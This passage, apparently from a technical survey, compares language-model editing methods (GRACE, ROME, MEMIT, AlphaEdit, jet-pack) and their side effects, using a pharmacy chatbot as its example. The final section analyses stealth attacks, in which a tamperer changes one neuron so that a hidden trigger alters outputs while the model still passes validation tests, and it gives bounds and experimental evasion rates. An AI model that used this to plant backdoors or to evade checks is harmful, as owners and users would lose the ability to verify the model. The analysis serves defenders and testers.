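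For unit vectors, a cosine of at least 0.995 is the same as a distance of at most 0.1. The detector therefore applies the same kind of test as GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aging with GRACE*. GRACE keeps a list of corrections beside one layer. Each correction has a key (the feature vector of a past error), a replacement vector and a radius. When a new input falls within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE passes on the replacement vector. Otherwise the layer operates as usual.

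Sutton and colleagues found similar false positive rates for GRACE and the jet-pack on mostly unrelated prompts, although the jet-pack's centred feature space has a higher intrinsic dimension. The jet-pack uses only standard network operations, while GRACE needs extra code and a conditional search that is less suited to graphics processors.

*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) adds neurons to the last feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, and freezes all the original weights. It adds one neuron for each wrong token. It trains each neuron to respond to its error and stay inactive on a stored sample of earlier inputs, so the neuron's selectivity depends partly on how well that sample represents future inputs.

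Huang and colleagues put the correction in the last layer because no later component can cancel it. Sutton and colleagues got their best results about halfway through the model, where the feature vectors are easiest to separate. A late layer gives more direct control over the answer, but the question may be harder to recognise there.

### Edits that reach every input

ROME and MEMIT have no detector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat one weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer as a memory. The signal for a subject, such as the Space Needle, is a key $k_*$, and the matrix returns a value $Wk_*$ that carries facts about it. To change a fact, ROME chooses a new value $v_*$ and alters the matrix so that $k_*$ returns it. For any other key $k$, the output then changes by

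$$\frac{\langle k_*,\,C^{-1}k\rangle}{\langle k_*,\,C^{-1}k_*\rangle}\,\big(v_*-Wk_*\big),$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text.

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject, so it receives the whole correction. For another input, the fraction is the inner product of its scaled key with the scaled $k_*$, divided by the inner product of the scaled $k_*$ with itself. Fisher's rule compares the same two quantities, apart from the centring, but it acts only if their ratio reaches a threshold. ROME adds the corresponding fraction of the correction to every input. If keys have 10,000 coordinates and $k_*$ has a typical length after scaling, the root-mean-square fraction is about 1 percent. One such edit may do no noticeable harm, but the changes to other inputs add up when an owner makes many edits.

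Some of this spread is intentional. ROME averages the key over 50 short random contexts to change a fact wherever the subject appears. On 10,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, it raised accuracy on the edited statement from 22.2 to 99.8 percent.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which distributes the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective, but ROME fits the new value exactly, while MEMIT fits it by least squares. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a single edit is less likely to destabilise the model with MEMIT than with ROME. MEMIT's updates are still linear, so they too affect unrelated inputs.

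| Method | Original weights | Place of the correction | Effect on an unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Unchanged | List beside one layer | None outside every radius |
| Transformer-Patcher | Unchanged | New neurons in the last feed-forward layer | Close to none if training succeeds |
| Jet-pack | Unchanged | New block about halfway through | None below the threshold |
| In-place edit | One neuron replaced | Existing layer | Close to none, apart from the loss of the old neuron |
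| ROME | One matrix changed | Middle layer | A share of the correction |
| MEMIT | Several matrices changed | Several layers | A share of each correction |

### Tests of single edits

Sutton and colleagues tested in-place edits on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. They drew 1,000 errors from each of two datasets, one of factual statements to complete and one of questions, and tried to correct them one at a time at every fourth layer. They counted any answer that differed from the dataset's as an error, even if it was true. An edit succeeded if the model's response began with the first token of the expected answer and contained the whole answer within 50 tokens, including the prompt.

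In the middle and later layers of all three models, almost no other prompt from the same dataset activated a detector. The researchers also tested 1,000 detectors per model on Pile-10k, a varied collection of texts. In Llama and GPT-J, none of the more than eight million detector-text pairs produced an activation.

They checked for wider side effects using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For each edit, they used 500 other prompts and divided the edited model's perplexity on the original model's text by the original model's perplexity on the same text, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

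| Model | False positive rate on Pile-10k | Perplexity ratio, in-place edit | Perplexity ratio, ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 (layer 21) | 1.0007 (layer 17) | 1.0363 (layer 17) |
| GPT-J | 0 (layer 18) | 1.0008 (layer 18) | 1.0680 (layer 18) |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.016% (layer 33) | – | – |

On this measure, a ROME edit changed Llama about 50 times as much as an in-place edit did, and GPT-J about 85 times as much. The comparison favours in-place edits because it measures only side effects. The researchers did not test whether either kind of edit also worked on rewordings of the prompt, as ROME edits are meant to.

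In-place edits in later layers changed performance slightly, mostly because they replaced an existing neuron. On a short science test, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 48.9 to 48.4 percent after each of three edits, and it fell by the same amount when the researchers set that neuron to zero without adding a correction. Its perplexity on the full Pile-10k texts was unchanged to four decimal places. A jet-pack avoids this loss because it doesn't replace any neurons.

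Early layers did worse for two reasons. First, their feature vectors have a low intrinsic dimension, so other prompts are more likely to fall within the detector's cap. This is probably because early layers have not yet combined much information from the rest of the prompt, so two questions that end with the same word can have similar vectors at that word. Second, the edit itself seems to have caused extra perplexity in early layers, most clearly in Mamba.

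The other difficulty is finding an output vector that produces the right answer. A change in an early layer passes through many more layers before it reaches the output, and each can weaken or redirect it. Success rates were therefore generally lower in early layers, even though the detector always responds to its own prompt.

### Newer editing methods

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to remove the side effects of ROME and MEMIT without adding a detector. It collects the keys of facts that the model should keep, finds the directions in which these keys hardly vary, and restricts each update to those directions. If $P$ is the projection onto them, then $Pk=0$ for every protected key $k$, so an update of the form $\Delta P$ does not change the output for $k$.

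Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with 2,000 edits per model. On Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer in 99.3 percent of cases and in 93.4 percent when the prompt was reworded. But the specificity score, which measures whether the model retains facts about closely related subjects, dropped from 89.5 to 69.0. It dropped from 83.4 to 75.7 on GPT-J and from 85.1 to 60.0 on the newer, smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

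These losses do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees protection only for the sample of keys that AlphaEdit used to compute $P$. Each correction can still partly affect a related subject outside the sample. In practice, AlphaEdit also treats very small variances as zero, so the protection is only approximate even within the sample.

Other recent work also tries to make edits more selective. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) chooses which layers to change for each edit, on the hypothesis that a model stores different facts in different layers. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), uses a selector to retrieve the stored knowledge that a query needs, a task similar to that of GRACE's keys. Jung, Son and Lim argue in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) that existing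 methods often overfit to the edited prompts during long series of edits, so the corrections generalise poorly and the model loses general ability.

The published scores can't be combined into a single ranking because the tests differ. AlphaEdit's specificity score comes from models with 2,000 edits, tested on questions about closely related subjects. Sutton and colleagues tested in-place edits one at a time, mostly on prompts unrelated to the edited one, which is a much easier test of selectivity. For a single error, a detector still has a structural advantage because it can leave other inputs alone without a list of everything to protect.

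### Outside the weights or inside them

Corrections kept outside the original weights are easy to remove without changing the others. In GRACE, the owner deletes one entry, and in a jet-pack, one row and one column. An in-place edit overwrites a neuron, so reversing it requires a copy of the old one. In Llama 3 8B, such an edit changes 8,192 numbers, about one weight in a million. A ROME edit to the same model can change all 59 million weights in a matrix, although two vectors are enough to describe the change. Subtracting that change may disturb later edits, because ROME computed them with the change in place.

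Separate corrections also make it easier to keep an audit trail. The pharmacy can store each entry with the question that produced the error, the approved answer, the date and the name of the person who signed off on the entry. It can also log each activation so that a pharmacist can check for misfires. The pharmacy can keep the same records for an in-place edit, but nothing in the weight file marks the new neuron as a correction.

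The choice also affects the model's fingerprint, a short code computed from the weight file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A corrector in a separate file leaves this fingerprint valid, which is especially useful if a regulator has certified that version of the model. The corrector needs its own fingerprint, because a change to the corrector can alter the answers just as a change to the weights can. After an in-place edit, the weight file no longer matches its recorded fingerprint, and nobody can tell from the mismatch alone whether the edit was an authorised correction or tampering. The owner can resolve this by recording the exact old and new values, so that anyone with the original file can apply the change and check that it produces the new fingerprint.

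The time an edit takes is rarely the deciding factor. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured an average of 0.13 seconds per edit for GRACE on GPT-2 XL and 0.64 seconds for ROME, compared with 23.4 seconds for a method that periodically retrained the model on all previous edits. Sutton and colleagues needed 20 to 30 seconds to evaluate a single in-place edit, so checking a correction can take much longer than making it.

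In-place edits are easier to distribute than an external corrector because they work in any software that runs the original model and remain in every copy of the weights. An external corrector protects only users whose software loads it. That is no problem for a pharmacy chain that runs the model on its own servers, but it could be for a company that ships the model inside other firms' products.

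If the pharmacy wants to correct only one exact wording, it can use a table that matches the text of the question and returns an approved answer. This is simpler than these methods and cannot misfire on any other text. But as Huang and colleagues point out, the slightest change in the input can defeat such a table. A corrector based on feature vectors is therefore worth the extra work only if it also recognises rewordings of the question.

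## Correcting many errors and their rewordings

A fault in a model usually shows up under many wordings of the same question. Customers may ask for the painkiller's maximum daily dose formally, with a typing error, by its brand name or in the middle of a longer message, and the model may give the wrong figure each time. A corrector built from one of these questions takes few resources because it responds only to a small region around one feature vector. Unlike a tamperer, who needs only one wording, the owner has to cover all of them to repair the fault.

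### How far a rewording moves the feature vector

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this distance for the keys that ROME and MEMIT use. For 100 facts in LLaMA-2, they generated ten rephrasings of each subject and compared the keys after ROME's scaling, which gives identical keys a similarity of 1. Rephrasing generally lowered the similarity below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9. Yet the keys of some different subjects, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, overlapped.

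A jet-pack detector uses different vectors, taken from the end of the prompt, so these figures don't transfer to it directly. But a detector that requires a cosine of 0.995 allows very little movement in those vectors. GRACE applies a similar distance test, and *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) tested it on Llama-2 with 839 edits. GRACE kept most of its corrections on the original prompts but gave the new answer to only 0.3 percent of the reworded ones.

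### Widening the acceptance angle

The obvious remedy is a wider cap. As an invented example, suppose the angles between the original painkiller question and its rewordings are normally distributed, with a mean of 25 degrees and a standard deviation of 7 degrees. The angles to questions about other painkillers are also normally distributed, with a mean of 45 degrees and a standard deviation of 8 degrees. In one month the pharmacy receives 1,000 rewordings and 50,000 questions about other painkillers.

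| Threshold $\theta$ | Acceptance angle | Rewordings missed | Other questions caught | Rewordings corrected | Wrong interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5.7° | 99.7% | 0.00005% | 3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 18.2° | 83% | 0.04% | 165 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 25.8° | 45% | 0.8% | 550 | 420 |
| 0.20 | 36.9° | 4.5% | 15% | 955 | 7,700 |

At 25.8 degrees, the corrector wrongly intervenes on 0.8 percent of harmless questions. Because these outnumber the rewordings fifty to one, it intervenes incorrectly almost as often as correctly, and each incorrect intervention gives a customer the dose for a different medicine. At 36.9 degrees, it repairs nearly the whole fault but causes about eight new errors for each one it removes.

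Narrow caps are very selective, but the same geometry makes them quickly less selective as they widen. On a sphere in nine-dimensional space, where close pairs are about as rare as in the middle of Llama 3 8B, widening a cap from 5.7 to 18.2 degrees makes it more than 9,000 times as large.

The example depends on the 20-degree gap between the two averages. With a larger gap, one angle could serve both purposes. Yan and colleagues sometimes found that a different subject was closer than a rewording. In such cases no angle works, and the owner needs a different way to measure closeness.

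### Learning which questions belong together

Li and colleagues train such a measure on rewordings the corrector should accept and on prompts about the same subject with a different meaning. On subjects absent from training, the learned measure recognised 99.1 percent of matching queries, compared with 18.0 percent for raw feature vectors. It wrongly accepted about 4 percent of non-matching cases.

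Much of this gain disappeared in the finished editor. Its gates, which run from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), had a mean activation of 0.860 on the original requests and 0.057 on rewordings. Across three models and three datasets, the editor gave the new answer to between 22 and 47 percent of rewordings and left at least 98 percent of out-of-scope answers unchanged. The researchers trace the shortfall partly to calibration, which sets each gate's threshold above the worst harmless example. Removing that step cost 96.5 points of locality, the share of other answers that stay the same, and slightly improved the results on rewordings. AlphaEdit, which has no detector, made the opposite trade on Llama 3.1 8B. It carried over to 81 percent of reworded CounterFact prompts, but locality fell to 33 percent. (CounterFact is the dataset of factual statements that most of these studies use.)

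Other results are more encouraging. Yan and colleagues added a trained adapter that draws the keys of equivalent subjects together. Success on their rewording and long-context tests rose by up to 66.4 percentage points, with little loss of locality. *EngramEdit* (2026) attaches updates to n-grams (short sequences of tokens). After 2,000 consecutive edits, 98 percent of 4,000 unseen paraphrases activated the right update, and 97 to 99 percent of those produced the new answer. The 2 percent that did not activate the right update accounted for half of all failures. A pharmacy would likely see more of these activation failures, because a customer who uses an unfamiliar brand name may type none of the stored n-grams.

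### Testing the whole answer

Many published success rates come from tests that are easier than ordinary use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies the two testing practices that inflate these rates most. The first is teacher forcing, in which testers feed the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake cannot affect later words. The second is cutting the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model adds. When the researchers let Llama-2 answer normally, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5 percent of its errors on real questions, compared with about 96 percent in the usual tests.

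They then varied the conditions separately on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. In the results below, the model generated its own text and a second model judged the answer.

| Condition | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, output cut at the right length | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% |
| Question alone, model stops by itself | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% |
| Instruction added, output cut at the right length | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
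| Instruction added, model stops by itself | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

The drop from the first row to the second comes from text that follows the correct answer. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model gave the right date but then said that it ends at noon on the following day. Such an answer would also have passed the test that Sutton and colleagues used for in-place edits. A pharmacy that replaces the whole response outside the model avoids this problem.

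GRACE's collapse in the third row has a different cause. An instruction before the question changes the feature vector, so GRACE no longer recognises it. Most companies put standing instructions before every customer's message, so engineers have to build a narrow corrector with those instructions in place. They may have to rebuild it whenever the instructions change.

### Ten thousand narrow correctors

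Instead of widening the angle, the pharmacy could store a separate narrow corrector for each wording. Two hundred faults with 50 wordings each would take 10,000 correctors. If corrector $i$ misfires on a random question with probability $p_i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one misfires}) \;\le\; p_1+p_2+\dots+p_{10{,}000}.$$

If each of 10,000 corrections misfires on at most one in a million questions, the total misfire rate is at most 1 percent, whether or not the misfires are independent. For a service with a million questions a month, that would be up to 10,000 wrong interventions a month. The measured guarantees are far weaker than one in a million. Llama's worst-case rate on factual prompts is 0.18 percent, and 10,000 times that is 1,800 percent, so the bound gives no guarantee.

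As correctors are added, conflicts between them grow faster than misfires. Ten thousand correctors form about 50 million pairs, a hundred times as many as 1,000 correctors do. If two detectors respond to the same question, the jet-pack adds both output vectors to the feature vector. This may do little harm when both produce the same answer, but it is harmful when they give doses for different medicines. The owner can find these conflicts before release by computing the cosine between every pair of detector directions, which takes one matrix multiplication, and then remove or narrow the conflicting correctors.

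Sutton and colleagues tested jet-packs that held 1,000 and 4,000 corrections at once. In most layers, very few prompts set off a detector by mistake, perplexity hardly changed, and few detectors responded to another correction's prompt. The exception was Mamba's early layers, which have low intrinsic dimension.

A larger test put 10,000 corrections into one layer of each model. In Llama, 17 of them stopped working once all the others were present, while all of them kept working in GPT-J and Mamba. No Wikipedia text activated any of Llama's detectors, but about nine of 10,877 other factual prompts (0.08 percent) did. The average misfire rate per detector was therefore less than one in ten million, far below the worst-case bound.

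These conditions suited the method because the researchers had removed duplicate prompts and any error for which they could not find a working output vector, and the remaining prompts were mostly unrelated. Fifty wordings of one dosage question would occupy a much smaller region, close to questions about similar medicines.

### Long series of edits to shared weights

Methods without detectors accumulate a different kind of damage, because each correction also slightly affects unrelated inputs. If keys have 10,000 coordinates, an unrelated input typically receives about 1 percent of each ROME correction. When these contributions point in unrelated directions, their sum grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 10,000 edits the unwanted change is about as large as one full correction. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) shows that such edits avoid interference entirely only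 if the directions in which the model stores different facts are exactly orthogonal after scaling.

Corrections interfere most when they are about the same subject. ROME and MEMIT take the key from the subject of a sentence, so corrections to a painkiller's maximum dose and to its safety in pregnancy use nearly the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that, in tests on GPT-J, a second edit about the same subject often undid the first. Edits about different subjects did much less harm to each other.

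In practice, models often break down well before 10,000 edits. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another and tested the results under realistic conditions. The editing methods corrected an average of 9.3 percent of the errors, with one form of fine-tuning reaching 40.5 percent and the other methods averaging about 3 percent. ROME's success rate fell to about 0.1 percent, and the model also lost nearly all its answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of those answers but corrected only about 2 percent of the errors.

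*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the breakdown to growth in the weights. The bound on the size of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits if each update ignores earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if each update protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit's does. The paper's own method keeps a running summary of all past keys and chooses each update so that the result equals a single joint fit of every edit so far. The bound then stays constant if the method changes one layer or treats several layers independently.

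Qwen3-8B remained stable through 10,000 single edits made by MEMIT with this change. Success on the edited CounterFact prompts fell only from 98.8 percent after 1,000 edits to 91.3 percent after 10,000, and accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. But success on paraphrases was 49 percent, and locality, already down to 11.3 percent after the first 1,000 edits, was 8.8 percent. Since MMLU accuracy hardly changed, the damage may be concentrated near the edited facts, or the locality score may be unusually strict. Either way, the model's stability does not show that the edits are selective.

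Two other papers also trace collapse to how updates build up. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits distort the weight matrices' dominant directions, which general abilities depend on. Its method filters out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) covers editors that remain stable over 20,000 edits because a running normalisation keeps successive updates small and nearly orthogonal, but that collapse immediately without it.

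### Errors that come in clusters

Clusters undermine the guarantee for single points, but an owner who wants to correct a whole group of similar errors can treat the cluster as the unit. In 2021 Gorban and colleagues replaced each point with a small ball of radius $R$, which they call a granule, inside a data cloud of radius 1. One linear rule should then accept every point in one granule and reject every point in all the others. The argument is the same as for single points, except that the excluded ball grows from radius $1/(2\alpha)$ to at most

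$$\xi=\frac{1}{2\alpha}+R\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right).$$

If the centres are uniformly distributed, the rule fails for a given pair of granules with probability at most $\xi^n$. The overall guarantee depends on the number of granules, regardless of how many points each one contains. For $\alpha=0.9$ and $R=0.1$, with centres up to $(1/0.9)^n$ times as dense as uniform ones, the theorem guarantees with 99 percent probability that a random granule can be separated from about 92,000 others in 100 dimensions, but from only 30 in 50 dimensions.

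The granules must be small, because even at $\alpha=1$ the bound becomes useless once $R$ reaches one quarter. The theorem also covers elongated granules if their successive axes shrink fast enough and the position of the centre remains uncertain when the orientation is known. If a granule's long axis points straight at the origin, the granule can extend to the origin, and then no rule of this form works. Most importantly for a corrector, errors and correct answers must lie in different granules, because the rule accepts or rejects each granule whole.

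A multi-corrector applies this idea with several simple correctors and a dispatcher. The dispatcher groups the known errors into clusters, assigns each new case to the nearest cluster and passes it to that cluster's corrector. When someone reports a new error, only the clusters and the affected corrector need updating.

Gorban and colleagues tried a version on an image network that classified 73 percent of its CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This time they clustered the correctly classified images and used a separate linear rule for each cluster to distinguish its images from errors. With ten clusters and 20 principal components, the system caught about 70 percent of the errors and passed about 70 percent of the correct answers. On 9,000 test images, that means catching about 1,700 errors and flagging almost 2,000 correct answers.

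In a related task, learning a new class of images, the benefit levelled off at about ten clusters. With 300 clusters in 100 dimensions the system overfitted, since each corrector had only about 170 examples, and in 300 dimensions its performance collapsed. Smaller clusters let each corrector target something closer to a single fault but leave less data for building it.

### Rejecting an answer instead of replacing it

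A single replacement answer can't correct a cluster of dosage errors, because each medicine has its own correct dose. But the pharmacy could reject every doubtful answer and send the question to a pharmacist. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) gives probability bounds for this kind of rejection that don't require high dimension or a particular distribution.

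Their corrector reduces the feature vector to a single score. The owner collects $M$ known errors, finds the score below which a chosen share $\Delta$ of them fall, and rejects any future answer that scores no higher. The guarantee rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It states that the observed distribution of $M$ independent scores differs anywhere from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2M\varepsilon^2)$. The corrector therefore rejects a new error with probability at least

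$$(\Delta-\varepsilon)\left(1-2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $\Delta$, and the owner can use the value that gives the best bound. With $\Delta=0.9$, the guarantee is 73 percent for 100 known errors, 84 percent for 1,000 and 88 percent for 10,000.

A similar bound applies to correct answers. If 10 percent of 10,000 correct examples fall below the threshold, the corrector will reject a new correct answer with probability at most about 12 percent. This second bound determines whether the corrector is useful, because a score unrelated to correctness also satisfies the theorem but would reject 90 percent of correct answers along with 90 percent of errors. High dimension may still help in finding a good score, even though the guarantee does not depend on it.

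The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, and the owner must choose the score without looking at the examples. A new medicine or a new group of customers can break the first condition. The theorem also applies to classifiers with a fixed list of labels and gives separate bounds for each label. To use it on a language model, the pharmacy would have to define a category such as "answers that state a dose" and have experts mark a sample of them right or wrong. The corrector can then catch rewordings and faults that nobody has reported, provided they resemble the sample.

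### When the owner wants a narrow correction

Sutton and colleagues deliberately make each edit change the response to only one prompt, to protect the model's other behaviour. They point out that GRACE loses selectivity when its acceptance regions widen to cover related prompts, and they regard this as an expected trade-off of generalisation. The trade-off is unnecessary when a known input recurs exactly. For example, a button in the pharmacy's app might always send the same question with the same instructions, or a program might fill in a fixed form. No paraphrases arrive in these cases, so the edit doesn't need to cover them, and even a slightly wider angle would only add risk.

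A table of approved answers can handle such inputs too, so a narrow edit is most clearly justified when the owner ships the weights to other firms and knows exactly what input their products will send. If those firms add their own instructions, the input no longer matches exactly, and the owner has to test the correction again in each product.

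## What testing can reveal about a tampered model

A pharmacy chain that gets its model from a redistributor can check it against a validation set without inspecting the weights. If any answers differ from the original model's, the chain has reason to investigate. A full match rules out broad damage, but how strongly it counts against a single hidden change depends on the number of tests, the geometry of the feature vectors and how the tester chose the questions.

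### The formal definition

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, introduced the term "stealth attack" and gave it a precise meaning. Let $F(u)$ be the original model's output for an input $u$, for instance the score it gives to one possible answer, and let $F_a(u)$ be the output after the change. The owner has a secret validation set $V$ of $M$ inputs and has recorded the original output for each. An $\varepsilon$-$\Delta$ stealth attack with trigger $u'$ succeeds if

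$$|F(u)-F_a(u)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } V, \qquad |F(u')-F_a(u')|\ge\Delta.$$

The first condition keeps every validation output within $\varepsilon$ of its recorded value. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can be zero, because some kinds of neuron output exactly zero below their threshold. The second condition requires the output on the trigger to change by at least $\Delta$, which in practice has to be large enough to change the answer.

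Under this definition, the owner compares the model's outputs with its earlier outputs rather than with correct answers, so an old mistake that the model still makes counts as a match. Success also depends on the validation set, so the same change can pass one set and fail another. The definition doesn't limit how often ordinary customers encounter the hidden response.

The validation set has to be secret. As Tyukin and colleagues point out, a tamperer who knows it and can change many weights could retrain the model to keep its outputs on that set and alter its output on one other input. This is easiest when the changed weights outnumber the inputs, and a model with eight billion weights has far more weights than any test list has questions. The theorems cover a case that is harder for the tamperer, who doesn't know the tests and changes only one neuron.

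### The 2020 bound

The first theorem follows from the ball argument. The feature vectors of the validation set may lie anywhere in a unit ball in $n$ dimensions, and the trigger's feature vector is uniformly distributed in the same ball. A test can expose the change only if the trigger falls in the excluded ball for that test, which fills at most a fraction $(2\alpha)^{-n}$ of the whole, where $\alpha$ is the margin. Adding this up over all the tests, the attack goes unnoticed with probability at least

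$$1-M\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha}\right)^n,$$

which approaches $1-M\,2^{-n}$ as the margin approaches 1.

In $n$ dimensions, each test can add at most $2^{-n}$ to the chance of detection. Guaranteeing detection therefore takes at least about 1,000 tests in 10 dimensions, a million in 20 and $10^{15}$ in 50, however the tests are chosen.

The theorem's random trigger is almost always near the surface, about as far from the centre as the most unusual test. A trigger that resembles an ordinary input may lie much closer to the centre, where tests have a better chance of finding it.

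### The 2021 bounds

*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* treats the trigger's distance from the centre as a separate quantity and randomises only its direction. Suppose the space is scaled so that every validation vector is within distance 1 of the centre. A test with feature vector $x$ can then expose the trigger only if the cosine of the angle between the two is at least $c/\|x\|$, where $c$ is the margin multiplied by the trigger's distance ($\gamma\delta$ in the paper). For a test at distance 1 from the centre, the required cosine is $c$.

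The trigger directions that such a test would catch form a cap on the sphere, and the cap's share of the sphere is the test's chance of success. Adding up the caps for $M$ tests gives

$$P(\text{unnoticed})\;\ge\;1-\frac{M}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\;\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n+1)/2)}\;\frac{(1-c^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{c},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Dimension matters mainly through the exponent. The ratio of gamma functions is only about $\sqrt{2/n}$.

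In an example with 200 dimensions, 2,500 tests and $c=0.3$, the trigger is roughly a third of the way from the sphere's centre to its surface, and the cap extends 72.5 degrees from its own centre. In three dimensions the cap would cover 35 percent of the sphere, but in 200 dimensions $(1-c^2)^{99.5}$ is only 0.000084, and the cap's share is about one in 126,000. Over 2,500 tests these shares add up to 0.02, so the attack goes unnoticed with probability at least 0.98.

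The bound reaches zero at about 126,000 tests, or 132,000 with the exact cap area. That many tests might still miss the trigger, because the sum counts overlaps between caps more than once. If 132,000 caps were placed at random, they would leave about 37 percent of the sphere uncovered. Tests on similar questions have caps that overlap more, so they leave more uncovered. Tests closer to the centre are much less likely to find the trigger. For a test halfway to the surface, the required cosine doubles to 0.6 and the chance of success drops to about two in $10^{21}$.

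The 2020 bound can't rise above $1-M\,2^{-n}$, but the new one approaches 1 in any fixed dimension as $c$ approaches 1. A large validation set can therefore miss tampering even in a layer with few dimensions. According to the paper, a trigger also always passes if its feature vector lies outside the ball that holds the validation data. Testers can shrink this blind spot by including unusual inputs.

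### When the trigger is imprecise

The calculation above assumes perfect accuracy, meaning that some input has exactly the feature vector the theory requires. Real inputs only come close. The paper measures the inaccuracy as the distance between the intended and the actual feature vector, divided by the intended vector's distance from the centre. For the same 200 dimensions, 2,500 tests and $c=0.3$, the paper gives the two bounds below, and the middle column follows from the first.

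| Inaccuracy | First bound | Most that one test can add | Bound for random validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 1 in 57,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 1 in 2,800 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | empty (−17.0) | 1 in 140 | 0.886 |
| 0.15 | empty (−161.9) | 1 in 15 | 0.533 |
| 0.20 | empty (−703.2) | 1 in 3.6 | 0.148 |

An inaccuracy of 0.10 can turn the trigger's direction by 5.7 degrees and move the trigger slightly closer to the centre. To allow for both, the proof widens each cap from 72.5 to about 80 degrees. Almost all directions in 200 dimensions are close to 90 degrees from any given one, so this small widening makes each cap nearly a thousand times as large.

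The first bound greatly overstates the attack's risk of detection because it assumes, for each test separately, that the error moves the trigger towards that test, and the error can't point towards all 2,500 tests at once.

The second bound avoids much of this by treating the validation data as random too. Its proof first excludes trigger directions that point too directly towards the middle of the data. This exclusion accounts for most of the gap between 0.886 and 1, and the number of tests hardly affects it. For the remaining directions, the probability that a random test would expose the trigger shrinks exponentially with dimension. By direct calculation, even 250,000 tests would lower the bound only to about 0.68. The paper uses the term "concentrational collapse" for this effect, in which a validation set that looks large by the first bound is still small by the second.

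The figure of 0.886 holds only if no ball contains more than 100 times its share of the validation data, relative to its volume. Tight clusters in 200 dimensions exceed that limit by an enormous factor, and trained networks probably contain clusters, so the second bound may not apply to a real model either.

### Attempts against real validation sets

The paper's experiments used small image networks of two designs. The researchers made 20 separate attempts to tamper with one network, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 87.6 percent accuracy. They made another 20 attempts on 20 separately trained copies of the other design, which classified handwritten digits from MNIST. An attempt passed only if it left the outputs for the whole validation set unaffected.

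| Data | Validation images | Change to the network | Attempts unnoticed | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Neuron added | 13 of 20 | 41–85% |
| MNIST | 2,475 | Neuron added | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| MNIST | 2,475 | Neuron replaced | 17 of 20 | 62–97% |

The intervals are wide because 20 attempts is a small sample. The CIFAR-10 interval also doesn't account for variation between networks, since all 20 attempts used the same one. In the seven CIFAR-10 failures, the new neuron gave a non-zero output for at least one validation image. An owner would have noticed this by comparing exact scores, but might have missed it by checking only the predicted classes.

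On MNIST, the added neuron stayed inactive in all 20 attempts, so the three failures with a replaced neuron most likely came from the loss of the old one. Networks often contain neurons that can be removed with little or no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing any one of 85 neurons in a 128-neuron layer changed no answers on the validation set. In MNIST networks with 100 or 400 neurons in the relevant layer, removing the least important neuron never changed more than 0.3 percent of the answers. If an owner tolerates a mismatch rate that small, a tamperer can replace a neuron without exceeding it.

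The MNIST trials also show that a tampered model can pass every test even when the theoretical limit on the chance of detection is 100 percent or more, and so rules nothing out. For the first attempt, each test had at most a 15.6 percent chance of exposing the tampering according to the theory, so the combined limit passed 100 percent after seven tests. The attempt still passed all 2,475. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* reports inaccuracies from 0.18 to 0.44 across the 20 attempts, but even with perfect accuracy, the limit for the first attempt would have been at least 100 percent over 2,475 tests.

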